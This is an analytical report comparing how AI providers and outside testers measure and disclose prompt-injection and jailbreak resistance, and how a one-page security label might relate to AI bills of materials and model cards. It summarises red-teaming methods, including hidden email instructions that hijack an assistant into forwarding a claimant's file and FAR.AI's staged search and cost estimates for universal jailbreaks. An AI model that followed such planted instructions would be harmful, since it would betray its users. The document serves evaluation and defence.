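| Surfaces with a rate | Tool use, coding, computer use, browser | One average for OpenAI's own tests; another for coding, tool use and computer use together | None | Agent tasks in one public benchmark |
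| Unit counted | Successful attempts; also goals or environments with at least one success | Attacks resisted (own test); chance of at least one success (Gray Swan) | No rate, only improvement on earlier models | Successful attacks |
| Attacker | Adaptive program (coding, computer use); professionals' attacks on Opus 4.7, reused (browser) | GPT-Red; 1,810 selected attacks (Gray Swan) | Not published | The benchmark's own attacks |
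| Repeated attempts | Up to 100 (tool use), 200 (coding, computer use) or 10 (browser) | Up to 15 (Gray Swan) | Not published | Not published |
| Safeguards | On and off (coding, computer use, browser) | On (Gray Swan) | Not published | On and off |
| Outside testing | Gray Swan's benchmark and attack tool; one-week bounty for outside attackers | Gray Swan | Four outside groups, but no injection rates | None found |
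| Sample result | Browser attempts: 31.5% off, 0.5% on | 8.5% within 15 attempts | None | 17.6% off, 1.75% on |

None of the four columns has the separate rate for email that the insurer needs. OpenAI's connectors test may have come closest, but OpenAI has retired it.

The insurer also has to find out whether the product it would buy matches the figure with safeguards on or the one with them off. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's 0.5% figure applies to its own browser products, and Opus 4.8 API customers don't get those safeguards. The Decoder explains that the zero Anthropic later reported for Opus 5 likewise depends on Auto Mode, which scans incoming material for hidden instructions and separately blocks dangerous actions. Without Auto Mode, the rate was 3.7% for Opus 5 and a better 0.93% for Sonnet 5, so a firm building its own product on the API could reasonably prefer the model that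 looks weaker in Anthropic's own apps.

Jailbreak results are no easier to compare. A buyer can learn something from OpenAI's card for Astra and Anthropic's card for Opus 5, but the two contain no scores that can be compared directly. OpenAI ran two tests on Astra, both without the filters it uses in production. The first is a fixed set of prompts, half of them from an attacker that OpenAI kept out of training, and the score is the share that the model refuses. OpenAI had designed the prompts to jailbreak its earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly, and Astra's lead over them is little help in comparing it with rivals. In the second test, the attacker adapts over a conversation, and Astra passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every one of a stated number of attempts. Anthropic tested how Opus 5 handles harmful requests in single messages and in conversations, and found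 that the model was safer with the instructions built into the claude.ai app than through the bare API.

### Converting a score into a rate doesn't help

If GPT-5.5's robustness score means it resisted 96.3% of attacks, its attack success rate was 3.7%. The rate for Opus 4.8 in the browser was 31.5%, which makes GPT-5.5 look about eight times as safe.

A test run on both models suggests the opposite. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Gray Swan benchmark results from Anthropic's card for Opus 5. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5, nearly four times the 5.5% rate against Opus 4.8.

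The subtraction was correct, but it didn't make the two figures comparable, because they come from different tests. The 3.7% covers attacks that OpenAI already knew about, arriving through connectors, while the 31.5% covers attacks that professionals had recently devised for web pages. The conversion does work within a single test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives an attack success rate of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Astra card gives the same result as 96.23% robustness.

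Scores from different companies may not be comparable, even on the same benchmark. Anthropic's card reports 20.0% for Sol within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan test, while OpenAI's reports 27.0%. The companies may have used different selections of attacks, different versions of Sol or different safeguards. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. A buyer who compares Opus 5's 2.0% with Astra's 8.5% is therefore using results from two runs whose scores for Sol differ by seven percentage points.

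That third model allows a rough correction. Sol's rate was 1.35 times as high in OpenAI's run as in Anthropic's. If the same factor applied to Opus 5, its 2.0% would become 2.7%, still well below 8.5%. This is weak evidence because the factor might differ between models, but it is better than any comparison a buyer could make from the 0.963 and the 31.5%. If providers can't agree on a test, they could at least all include the same reference model in their own tests.

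Comparing one provider's models over time can also mislead buyers, because the tests change. Anthropic reported a browser attack success rate of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 without safeguards and 31.5% for Opus 4.8, but the second figure comes from a newer test with harder attacks. Anthropic hired professionals to find those attacks because the old ones had stopped working. Opus 4.8 had an attack success rate near zero on the previous automated browser test, and on the new test it did better than Opus 4.7, whose rate was 40.0%.

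### How much the wider industry discloses

The companies in the table are among the more forthcoming. The AI Agent Index covers agents, products in which a model uses tools such as a browser to carry out tasks. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes the latest edition, for which researchers filled in 45 fields on each of 30 prominent agents, using public information up to the end of 2025 and correspondence with the developers.

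The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no data from third-party testing for 23. Developers had documented prompt-injection vulnerabilities for two agents. Only four agents had a system card of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The share of safety-related information that was missing was 43% for chat agents, 63% for business agents and 64% for browser agents, which constantly read strangers' web pages.

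Almost all the agents from outside China run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so their developers could cite the model's card. Leon Staufer, who led the update, objects that the card doesn't cover an agent's tools, memory and permissions, which also shape its behaviour. If the insurer buys a finished assistant from a software company, it needs more than a good result for the underlying model. However, the index measures only what developers disclose, so an agent with no published results may have passed thorough tests in private.

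*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 model developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, covering topics from training data to the effects of a model after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36.

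The average may have fallen partly because the researchers changed the indicators and added companies they had not scored before. But most companies scored in both years also lost points, including Meta (29), OpenAI (14), Google (6) and Anthropic (5). Companies that wrote their own transparency reports for the index scored considerably higher. The researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic.

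For a security label, the findings about evaluations matter more than the totals. Companies tested their main models extensively but seldom explained their methods well enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Anthropic satisfied all but two of the indicators that OpenAI did, and several more. The two it missed were a bug bounty for AI flaws and a policy on keeping and deleting data. The data policy would be near the top of the insurer's list. Wan and colleagues suggest that the big companies want to avoid a bad ranking but have little to gain from a very good one.

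In a third survey, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for their unusual detail and scored them against STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report independently before all three settled any disagreements. They also invited the companies to object.

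Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one of the three reports, and the other seven were met by none. No report included a sample question, for example, or fully described how the testers had tried to get the best performance out of the model. The reports also differed in what they left out. All three used a version of the same virology test, but Google gave confidence intervals without human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores without confidence intervals.

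The format of that virology test affected its result. OpenAI let its models choose a single correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. When the test's developer, SecureBio, later required them to pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, a difference the easier format had hidden. These tests measure what a model can do, not how well it resists attack, so the survey is only indirect evidence about security reporting. Still, a company that leaves out the conditions of a biological weapons test is unlikely to be more careful when it reports how well its model resists hidden instructions in email.

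### How disclosing more can make a provider look worse

VentureBeat reported in a subheading that attackers had hijacked Anthropic's browser agent 31.5% of the time. It could not report a rate for Google, because Google had published none. VentureBeat argued that the figure counts in Anthropic's favour, but a buyer who skims the coverage will remember that Anthropic had the alarming number.

Providers that report results for more surfaces are more likely to publish a figure that makes them look bad. With safeguards and thinking on, single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time in the browser, 2.09% in coding and 5.11% in computer use. If Anthropic had published only the browser figure, the model would have seemed about ten times as resistant as the computer-use figure suggests. Reporting repeated attempts has a similar effect. In an earlier comparison, VentureBeat highlighted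 the 78.6% success rate against Opus 4.6 in computer use after 200 attempts without safeguards, compared with 17.8% on the first attempt. VentureBeat also noted that OpenAI and Google had published no comparable figures.

Detailed tables also contain oddities that a summary would hide. For Opus 4.8 in computer use, turning the safeguards on seems to raise the attack success rate within 200 attempts from 50.0% to 57.1%. The test had only 14 cases, so each is worth about seven percentage points, and the whole increase comes from one case in which one of the 200 attempts succeeded. Anthropic explains this in a footnote.

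A provider may also accept a worse score for a good reason. With safeguards on, Opus 4.8 did slightly worse than Opus 4.7 in coding. Anthropic says it prefers the new balance because the safeguards raise fewer false alarms. To judge whether that benefit justifies the worse score, a buyer would need the false-alarm rate or the share of ordinary tasks completed.

When a provider publishes no figures, some buyers will find only those published by its competitors. Anthropic's card for Opus 5, for example, gives Muse Spark's attack success rate on the Gray Swan benchmark as 16.5% within 15 attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported an earlier Gray Swan test in which attack success rates against models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 reached 92%. Attackers needed 100 attempts to reach 63% against Opus 4.5. A company that does badly in such a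 comparison might want to publish its own results, or it might decide that a second bad number would only prolong the bad publicity. VentureBeat advises buyers to treat any surface without a published rate as untested, which would at least mean that publishing nothing was no longer a provider's safest choice.

Providers give some reasons for disclosing less. OpenAI says it dropped the connectors test because it was saturated. That is a fair reason to move to a harder test, but running both tests on one generation of models would have let buyers relate the old scores to the new ones. Anthropic stopped reporting direct prompt injection, in which the user is the attacker, because it considers hidden instructions a more relevant threat to businesses. VentureBeat found that reasoning sound but pointed out that the change makes it harder to compare results between years.

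In its instructions to an AI model that it had asked to check a draft of the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic gave more general reasons for withholding information. The company did not want to reveal competitively sensitive information, draw attention to ways of misusing the model, or publish claims that it hadn't properly substantiated. These reasons concerned the chapter on the model's own conduct. The first two would apply more strongly to the text of an attack than to the percentage of attacks that worked.

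Reed and colleagues add that developers may want to keep test questions out of training data. They suggest publishing a single example, with any dangerous details removed. For a prompt-injection test, that could be an old attack that no longer works, which would show buyers how hard the attackers had tried.

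## How does a label differ from a software bill of materials and a model card?

A software bill of materials (SBOM) names the parts of a product, like the list of ingredients on packaged food. A security label is more like the nutrition panel. A model card is a longer document in which a provider describes a model, its intended uses and its test results. Proposals for AI versions of the SBOM already include a field that could hold a label's results, but nobody has specified which results belong in it.

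### What a software bill of materials is for

Most software contains parts that other people wrote, and those parts contain further parts. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner organisations, calls for a list of all these parts. Each entry gives a component's name, version and producer, and a hash, which is a short fingerprint calculated from the component's file. Most SBOMs use one of two machine-readable formats, SPDX or CycloneDX.

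Suppose researchers find a flaw in version 2.3 of a library for opening PDF files that lets a malicious PDF take over a computer. The insurer searches the SBOMs of the 60 products it runs and finds version 2.3 in four, including one whose vendor didn't know the library was there because it came inside another component. The insurer disconnects those four until it can install the fixed version, 2.4, and leaves the other 56 alone. CISA wants SBOMs to be complete enough that a customer can tell a product isn't affected when the flawed component isn't on its list.

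This works because the flaw is in the file. Every product with version 2.3 contains the flawed code, though some may never run it, and replacing the file removes the flaw.

Suppose the insurer is choosing between two email assistants built on the same version of the same model. One scans incoming email for hidden instructions and asks an employee before it forwards a file. The other does neither. An email with a hidden instruction to forward a claimant's policy file succeeds in 2% of attempts against the first assistant and 30% against the second. The insurer can't work out either figure from the SBOMs, which have the same entry for the model. An entry for the scanner would show that the first product has one, but not how many attacks it catches. There is also no patched version to install, because the weakness depends on how the provider trained the model and on everything the vendor built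 around it, rather than on one faulty piece of code.

A bill of materials helps with some problems specific to AI. If somebody finds that an attacker planted false examples in a public dataset, the insurer can look up which of its products contain a model trained on that dataset, provided the vendors listed their datasets.

### What the G7 agencies want an SBOM for AI to contain

On 12 May, CISA (2026) announced a list of minimum elements for an AI software bill of materials (SBOM), which it wrote with its counterparts in the other G7 countries and the EU. One purpose is to speed up responses to vulnerabilities and breaches, according to the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI's page *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026). The list, by the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, has seven clusters with 50 fields in total. These fields are voluntary and add to those in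 an ordinary SBOM.

The working group doesn't sort the fields by how much they would reveal, so the last column below is a judgement.

| Cluster (number of fields) | What it covers | Could a closed-model provider fill it in without revealing trade secrets? |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata (10) | Who wrote the SBOM, when and with which tool; the author's digital signature | Yes |
| System-level properties (9) | The product's name, version, producer and components; how data moves through it; what happens to users' data | Mostly, though a detailed map of the system could reveal its design |
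| Models (13) | Name, version, producer, hash and licence; size, architecture and training; links to model cards | Name, version, hash, licence and links: yes. The rest is often secret |
| Datasets (10) | Name, contents, origin, statistics, sensitivity and licence | Only in general terms |
| Infrastructure (2) | The software and hardware that the system runs on | Partly |
| Security properties (4) | Protective measures, certifications, a link to the producer's security contact file, links to known vulnerabilities | Yes, if it names the kinds of safeguard and omits their settings |
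| Key performance indicators (2) | Security metrics; operational figures such as uptime and time to resolve incidents | Yes |

A provider can safely publish the hash because nobody can reconstruct the weights from it, but the insurer can't do much with it because checking a hash requires the weights file. The hash would be more useful to an outside auditor who has access to the weights and wants to confirm which version they are.

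The fields closest to a security label are in the last two clusters. A provider might list input and output filters, tools against prompt injection, or training that makes the model harder to manipulate under "security controls", so the insurer would know which safeguards exist. "Security metrics" is the only field meant for security test results, and the working group defines it in one sentence, with robustness to manipulation as its example. The definition doesn't specify a test, a type of attacker, a number of attempts, or whether safeguards should be on. Anthropic could correctly enter the 31.5% from its browser test and OpenAI the 0.963 from its old connectors test, but buyers couldn't compare the two.

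The group also considered a field for how much a system can decide on its own, but left it out, partly because countries may treat autonomy differently. The insurer would want this information because a hijacked assistant that can send files without asking does more damage than one that only drafts replies.

### Why a list needs both suppliers and customers behind it

In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) doubt that the G7 list can serve as a minimum. They object that its fields are voluntary and that some, including "security controls", are so open-ended that companies would fill them in differently. Friedman led the US government's work on SBOMs at NTIA and CISA.

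Their own starting point has 21 fields, mostly for names, versions, suppliers, licences and hashes. None is for security results, although one links to model cards and evaluation reports. They acknowledge that an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) can show a system's components but can't fully capture how the system behaves at a given moment, especially when it uses outside tools and data.

The memo argues that adoption needs work on supply and demand together. Companies need an agreed list of fields and tools to fill them in automatically, and customers or regulators have to require the result. If nobody requires it, the people writing the specification have no deadline, and companies may dismiss the work as an academic exercise.

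Requiring AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) before anyone has agreed on their contents could produce incompatible versions. If a bank, a hospital and a ministry each wrote their own requirements, a provider selling to all three would have to describe the same model in three ways, and each customer would need its own software and training to handle what its suppliers sent. Friedman and Leiserson expect this burden to make vendors more likely to oppose the requirements altogether. A weaker rule, requiring suppliers only to keep an internal inventory, would avoid incompatible versions, but customers would have to take the supplier's word that the inventory exists and ask about each new threat.

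They therefore recommend a joint process with a published timetable. Their model legislation gives an official 540 days to settle the minimum fields and another 180 to write them into procurement rules, so a requirement could be two years away even if a government adopted the proposal today. Security labels could fragment in the same way, because a buyer who wrote RiskRubric's or Securin's format into a contract would make it harder to agree on a common one.

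Many of the largest providers treat their training data as a trade secret, so its origin will often be missing for the most widely used models. In the memo, Friedman and Leiserson would keep the field anyway and have the supplier record the gap. For ordinary SBOMs, CISA also asks authors to state whether missing information is unknown or withheld. That distinction would address NTIA's complaint about AI documentation. A label should adopt CISA's rule, because "not tested" and "tested, result withheld" would give the insurer different reasons to worry.

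### From listing parts to scanning them

*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes three pilot projects at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. In the first, the researchers designed an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) with ten categories, from training data to ethics. Many entries relied on statements by the model's publisher that nobody could check, and filling in the form by hand took too much work. In the second, they tried the AIBOM on the laboratory's own AI platform and on Meta's Llama 3.3. They concluded that a list of components doesn't show how those components combine to create a vulnerability.

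For the third pilot they built the AI Risk Scanning (AIRS) framework, in which software runs checks on a model and saves the evidence. It has 41 fields. This was the only pilot that used GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and it used a compressed copy. The paper reports three results:

- Some model file formats can hide code that runs as soon as somebody loads the model. The scanner blocked a file in one of these formats.
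- The researchers changed a single byte in one of the model's files. Its hash no longer matched, and the scanner rejected it.
- A contamination probe looked for signs that the model had already seen certain texts, based on how probable it found their wording. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.646 on contaminated material and 0.512 in a control run.

The file checks worked as intended in two staged cases, which is a small test. The probe used only 30 items, and the researchers recommend it for deciding what to investigate further, not for certifying a model. The abstract also mentions probes for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), but the paper gives no results for them.

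Most of the 41 fields are of limited use for a closed model. Calculating hashes, scanning file formats and looking for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that an attacker could have attached, all require the model's files, so only the provider or an auditor it trusts can do them. The contamination probe needs the probabilities that the model assigns to words, so an outsider could run it only if the API returned them. Jailbreak tests and attempts to extract personal data need only prompts and replies. These checks are the most like a label's, but AIRS makes them optional, and it omits prompt injection through connected tools.

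Nathanson and colleagues also checked whether existing SBOM formats could hold this evidence. Of the 26 AIRS fields they compared in detail, they found counterparts for nine in SPDX 3.0 and seven in CycloneDX 1.6 as of October 2025. Both formats could record a model's name, version and licence. Neither had a place to record that a loader had blocked an unsafe file, how the provider had compressed the model, which adapters it had attached, or what a contamination or backdoor probe had found. SPDX could hold a summary of benchmark results, but they found no equivalent in CycloneDX. Some of these gaps may have narrowed since, because the maintainers of both formats are still adding support for AI, and Friedman and Leiserson credit both with significant progress.

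### How model cards grew into system cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted each released model to come with one or two pages on its intended uses, test data, results and limits. One of their sample cards, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, gives separate error rates for younger and older men and women. An overall error rate could have hidden a group for whom the program worked badly. The same reasoning supports giving each surface its own line on a security label.

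Large providers now also publish system cards, which cover a model together with its safeguards. A 150-page card, like the one for Claude Opus 4.5, can include methods and awkward details that a label would omit, but a firm comparing five products won't read 750 pages. Nathanson and colleagues write that system cards remain largely descriptive and seldom include evidence that software can check.

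A draft US standard would make model cards more uniform. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) sets out templates for documenting datasets and models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the draft in July as AI 300-1, took comments until 16 September, and plans to submit a final version to the international standards process. The model template has eight headings: identity, intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and governance. A provider that follows the template must put information under the heading it fits, so readers would at least know where to look.

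The template makes only the identity heading mandatory. NIST also offers a more detailed version, which recommends evaluation results but leaves results under attack and third-party tests optional. A provider could therefore follow either version and publish nothing about prompt injection.

The draft also covers only the model's architecture and weights. It excludes filters that check the model's output, because NIST found no principled way to include some parts of a system and leave out others. The draft therefore doesn't describe the model and filters together, which is what the insurer would buy.

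The draft's rule on "profiles" may be its most useful part for a security label. Anybody can write a profile that makes optional headings mandatory and adds new fields. A group of buyers could write one that requires attack success rates from named tests, instead of inventing a new standard. They would still have to persuade providers to follow it, and to report results with safeguards on even though the draft covers only the model.

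### The three documents compared

| | SBOM for AI | Model card or system card | Security label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Components, versions, origins and licences | Uses, design, tests and limits; a system card adds safeguards | Results of a few standard security tests, and the conditions of each |
| Main reader | Security staff and their software | Developers, researchers and regulators | Buyers comparing products |
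| Length | Grows with the number of components | One or two pages in 2019; now sometimes more than 100 | One page |
| Format | SPDX or CycloneDX | Mostly prose, arranged as the provider likes | Fixed fields, the same for every provider |
| Author | The producer, or somebody who scans the product | The provider | The provider or an outside tester |
| Access needed | The files and supply records for a full list | The provider's internal records and results | An API for results with safeguards on; usually the provider's help for results with them off |

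### Should the label stand alone?

Ideally, providers would publish the same results twice, on a one-page label for people and as a signed entry in the "security metrics" field of an SBOM for AI, with a link to the full system card. For the fictional Sample Assistant, the entry for email would give the 29% success rate within 100 attempts, its interval of 23% to 36%, the test's name and the label's fine print. Without those details, the signed field would have the same problem as the G7 version.

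Software could then do work that a buyer would otherwise do by hand. The G7 list includes the date of a system's latest update, so the insurer's software can flag a test result as out of date if the system was updated after its security test. This matters most for closed models, because they run in the provider's cloud and can change without the customer installing anything. CISA warns that cloud software changes so often that a new SBOM for each change might overwhelm both providers and buyers, so they would have to agree on which changes require a new test.

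An SBOM also lists a product separately from the model inside it. A software company that sells the insurer a finished assistant could pass on the provider's results for the model and add its own results for the assistant, tested with its tools and permissions. The signature would show who issued the figures and that nobody had altered them since, but not that the tests were sound.

The label should also exist outside the SBOM, because the managers who choose a product may never open one. A provider that refuses to list its training data might also decline to publish an AI bill of materials, and any security results reported only there would go unpublished too. Providers could publish the one-page label now, without waiting for agreement on dozens of fields about datasets and hardware. If they use fixed field names, software can later copy the figures into SPDX or CycloneDX.

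## What can outsiders measure with ordinary access to a closed model?

Anyone with an API account and a few thousand dollars can measure how often attacks succeed against the version of a closed model that customers use. Such tests can produce most of the test results on a label, including those for jailbreaks, prompt injection, leaked instructions and insecure code. An outsider can't measure what the model would do without the provider's filters, whether it has a hidden backdoor, or how well the provider guards the weights.

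### How FAR.AI tested four closed models

FAR.AI's July 2026 ranking shows how much an outsider can measure. Its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard*, describes tests of Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 through the providers' APIs. The researchers assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They also made 1,500 jailbreaks from 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources. Software combined the blocks at random for 1,000 of the jailbreaks, and one experienced attacker chose the combinations for the other 500.

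Trying every jailbreak on every request against all four models would have taken more than two million attempts, so the researchers worked in three stages. They first tried each jailbreak on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of them, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on half of those, they tried it on all 72. FAR.AI calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one domain.

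| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided ones | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

Without jailbreaks, the models rarely gave real help. When the researchers asked each question ten times this way, Grok did so for 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini and Sol for one each, and Fable 5 for none.

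Against Grok, 77% of the expert's jailbreaks were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the press release, adds the two counts together and reports 448 for Grok. That total means little because it would have been higher if the expert had written more jailbreaks. The two searches' success rates had a correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of model and domain for Grok and Gemini, so both searches found the same weak points. A cheap automated search can therefore show where a model is weak, but it understates how weak the model is there.

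The researchers also tested Grok 4.3, the previous version. In biology, ten of the expert's jailbreaks were universal against Grok 4.3 and none were universal against Grok 4.5. A buyer who saw only the total would have missed this improvement. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse, so a buyer who assumed that the newer version was safer would have been wrong about those domains.

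A language model graded the replies, and people checked 600 of its verdicts. It counted 2.3% of the failed jailbreaks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If those errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%, the threshold for counting as universal. In biology the grader missed 33% of successes, so even a jailbreak that always worked would score only about 67%, below the threshold.

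Random search found no universal biology jailbreak against any of the four models. The grader may be part of the reason, but it can't be the whole reason, because the expert found ten such jailbreaks against Grok 4.3. Filters probably contributed too, since every provider's API blocked at least 80% of the biology requests before the model wrote anything, even with no jailbreak applied.

The missed successes mean the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. Missed successes are less likely to explain the zeros for the other two, because people who checked 200 replies from earlier Claude and GPT models found no successful jailbreaks.

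### What a jailbreak costs to find

The $58 and $278 are FAR.AI's spending on random search against each model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. They imply total spending of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini, so a university group or a large buyer could afford to repeat the test.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, and many of the 63 may be minor variations on one idea. The report therefore also estimates the cost for an attacker who tries one candidate at a time. This attacker tests each candidate on eight requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, checks the survivors on about a hundred, and stops at the first universal one. The estimate is roughly

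cost = price of one attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before one works

with an upward correction if the successful jailbreaks are near-duplicates. Leaving out biology, the result is $102 to $206 per domain for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. An attacker who skips the quick check on eight requests would pay $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the method, so a label that prints one should name the method used. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24 for Grok in the cyber domain, where the estimate above gives $206. It also says that a $58 attack extracted harmful information in every domain, but the technical report found no universal jailbreak against Grok 4.5 in biology. The order of the models is more reliable, because Grok was the cheapest to break and Gemini the next cheapest under every setting the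 researchers tried.

For the two models that withstood every jailbreak tested, FAR.AI could calculate only a lower bound on the cost of finding one that works. If 1,000 random jailbreaks all fail, working ones probably make up less than about 3 in 1,000 of the pool, by the same reasoning as for any clean test result. An attacker drawing from that pool would then need at least 333 tries on average, and the lower bound is the cost of that many tests.

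The $14,200 therefore reflects the size of the search and can't be used to rank Fable 5 against Sol. The true figure for either could be $15,000 or several million dollars. That true figure is also an average, so a lucky attacker might pay far less.

FAR.AI acknowledges other limits. Its figures are for an attacker who already has its toolkit, so they are useful for comparing how hard the models are to jailbreak, but they aren't market prices. The graders checked that replies were specific and relevant, but not that the instructions were correct. Most importantly, none of the jailbreaks adapted to the target's replies. FAR.AI left adaptive attacks for a later edition because they cost much more to run, but notes that they can be especially effective against the most robust models. The zeros for Fable 5 and Sol are therefore the results most likely to change under a harder test.

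A count also doesn't show how serious each universal jailbreak is. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft scale from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The scale scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four questions: how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then. If providers adopt it, a label could report how serious the worst jailbreak found is, as well as how many were found.

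### A pass mark instead of a score

FAR.AI also published a pass mark, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets version 1.0 if no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the kinds in FAR.AI's collection can reliably produce real help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard requires only publicly known defences that several providers already use.

A single universal jailbreak is enough to prove that a model fails, and a failure shows that the provider has left out protection that its competitors have. Passing proves much less, because FAR.AI tried only 1,500 of the more than 100 million combinations that the building blocks allow. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* reports that the UK AI Security Institute eventually broke through the safeguards of every system it tested.

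A pass mark is easy to write into a contract, and FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems. But it shouldn't replace scores, because it would hide differences between models. Grok and Gemini both fail, although finding a jailbreak at random cost almost five times as much for Gemini. Providers can also train their models and filters on the published kinds of attack, as FAR.AI wants them to. That would make the models safer, but a later pass would then be weaker evidence about attacks outside the collection. The label should give the measured rates and the version of the standard alongside the result.

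The standard also doesn't penalise a provider for blocking too much, so a model that refused every question about chemistry would pass the chemical part. Scale AI's *Fortress*, another test of safeguards, checks for this by pairing each of its more than 1,010 harmful prompts with a harmless one. Scale AI ranks models by how much harmful help they give and shows in brackets how often they refuse harmless requests. It has released 500 of the prompts and keeps another set private.

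### Other scorecards from outside

The insurer can't learn from these results whether a claimant's email could hijack its assistant, because FAR.AI sent its jailbreaks as chat messages and gave the models no tools. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker is more useful because, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, one of its 17 benchmarks tests prompt injection. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, at 94.3%.

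Google gave no injection rate for Gemini 3, but the tracker does, which shows that an outsider can supply a number that a provider leaves out. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself and controls the findings. But it also works with companies it grades, including Nvidia, with which it developed 12 new benchmarks that it is releasing. Nvidia ranked last, which is some evidence that the partnership hasn't softened the results.

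RiskRubric looks the most like a label. Sima, who chairs an AI safety initiative at the Cloud Security Alliance, wrote that RiskRubric covered more than 40 models when it launched in August 2025 and would update their grades every month. Each model's overall grade combines its grades for transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. The tests include more than 1,000 prompts for reliability and more than 200 attacks.

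Two hundred attacks are too few to separate similar models, since a measured rate of 5% could mean a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 9%. Two of the six parts of the overall grade, transparency and reputation, don't measure resistance because they come from the provider's disclosures and the model's history. A well-documented model could therefore earn a better overall grade than a more resistant one, so the security grade alone would be more useful to the insurer. At launch, readers could download the report cards but not the test logs, which Sima promised for the following months.

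Securin's *A Radical Transparency Approach to AI Security* presents the company's label as the first structured security report card for AI models. The label covers products such as ChatGPT and Grok as well as firms' in-house models. Securin refers readers to its blog for the method. Because Securin sells security services, a bad grade could help it find customers. Buyers should ask such a company for the same details they would expect with any other label.

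0DIN's *llm rankings* include raw counts, which makes the results easier to check. For example, 492 of 1,385 attacks (36%) succeeded against GPT-5.4, and 187 of 1,385 (14%) succeeded against Claude 4.5 Haiku. The counts also show that Gemini 3.5 Flash faced 1,683 attacks, so its 18% comes from a different set, which percentages alone would hide. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* have one index for common jailbreaks and prompt injections and a separate one for attacks on models that carry out tasks in several steps. F5, too, sells AI security testing.

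Scorecards from groups with nothing to sell have different weaknesses. MLCommons, which runs the AILuminate benchmarks, published its jailbreak grades without naming the models, so the grades can't help a buyer choose. Stanford University's HELM Safety benchmark names the models but averages five tests, including ones for social bias and refusing harmless questions, so the average can hide weak resistance to attack. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists averages of 0.84 out of 1 for Grok-4 and 0.98 for GPT-5. On HarmBench, the test most concerned with resisting attack, Grok-4 scored 0.40 and GPT-5 scored 0.98. Grok-4's average was much higher than its HarmBench score because it scored at least 0.92 on each of the other four tests.

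### What ordinary access can't show

An outsider usually can't test a closed model separately from its filters. FAR.AI sent 360 requests to Fable 5 without any jailbreaks, and Anthropic's API blocked all of them. The test therefore couldn't show what Fable 5 would say to an attacker who got past the filter.

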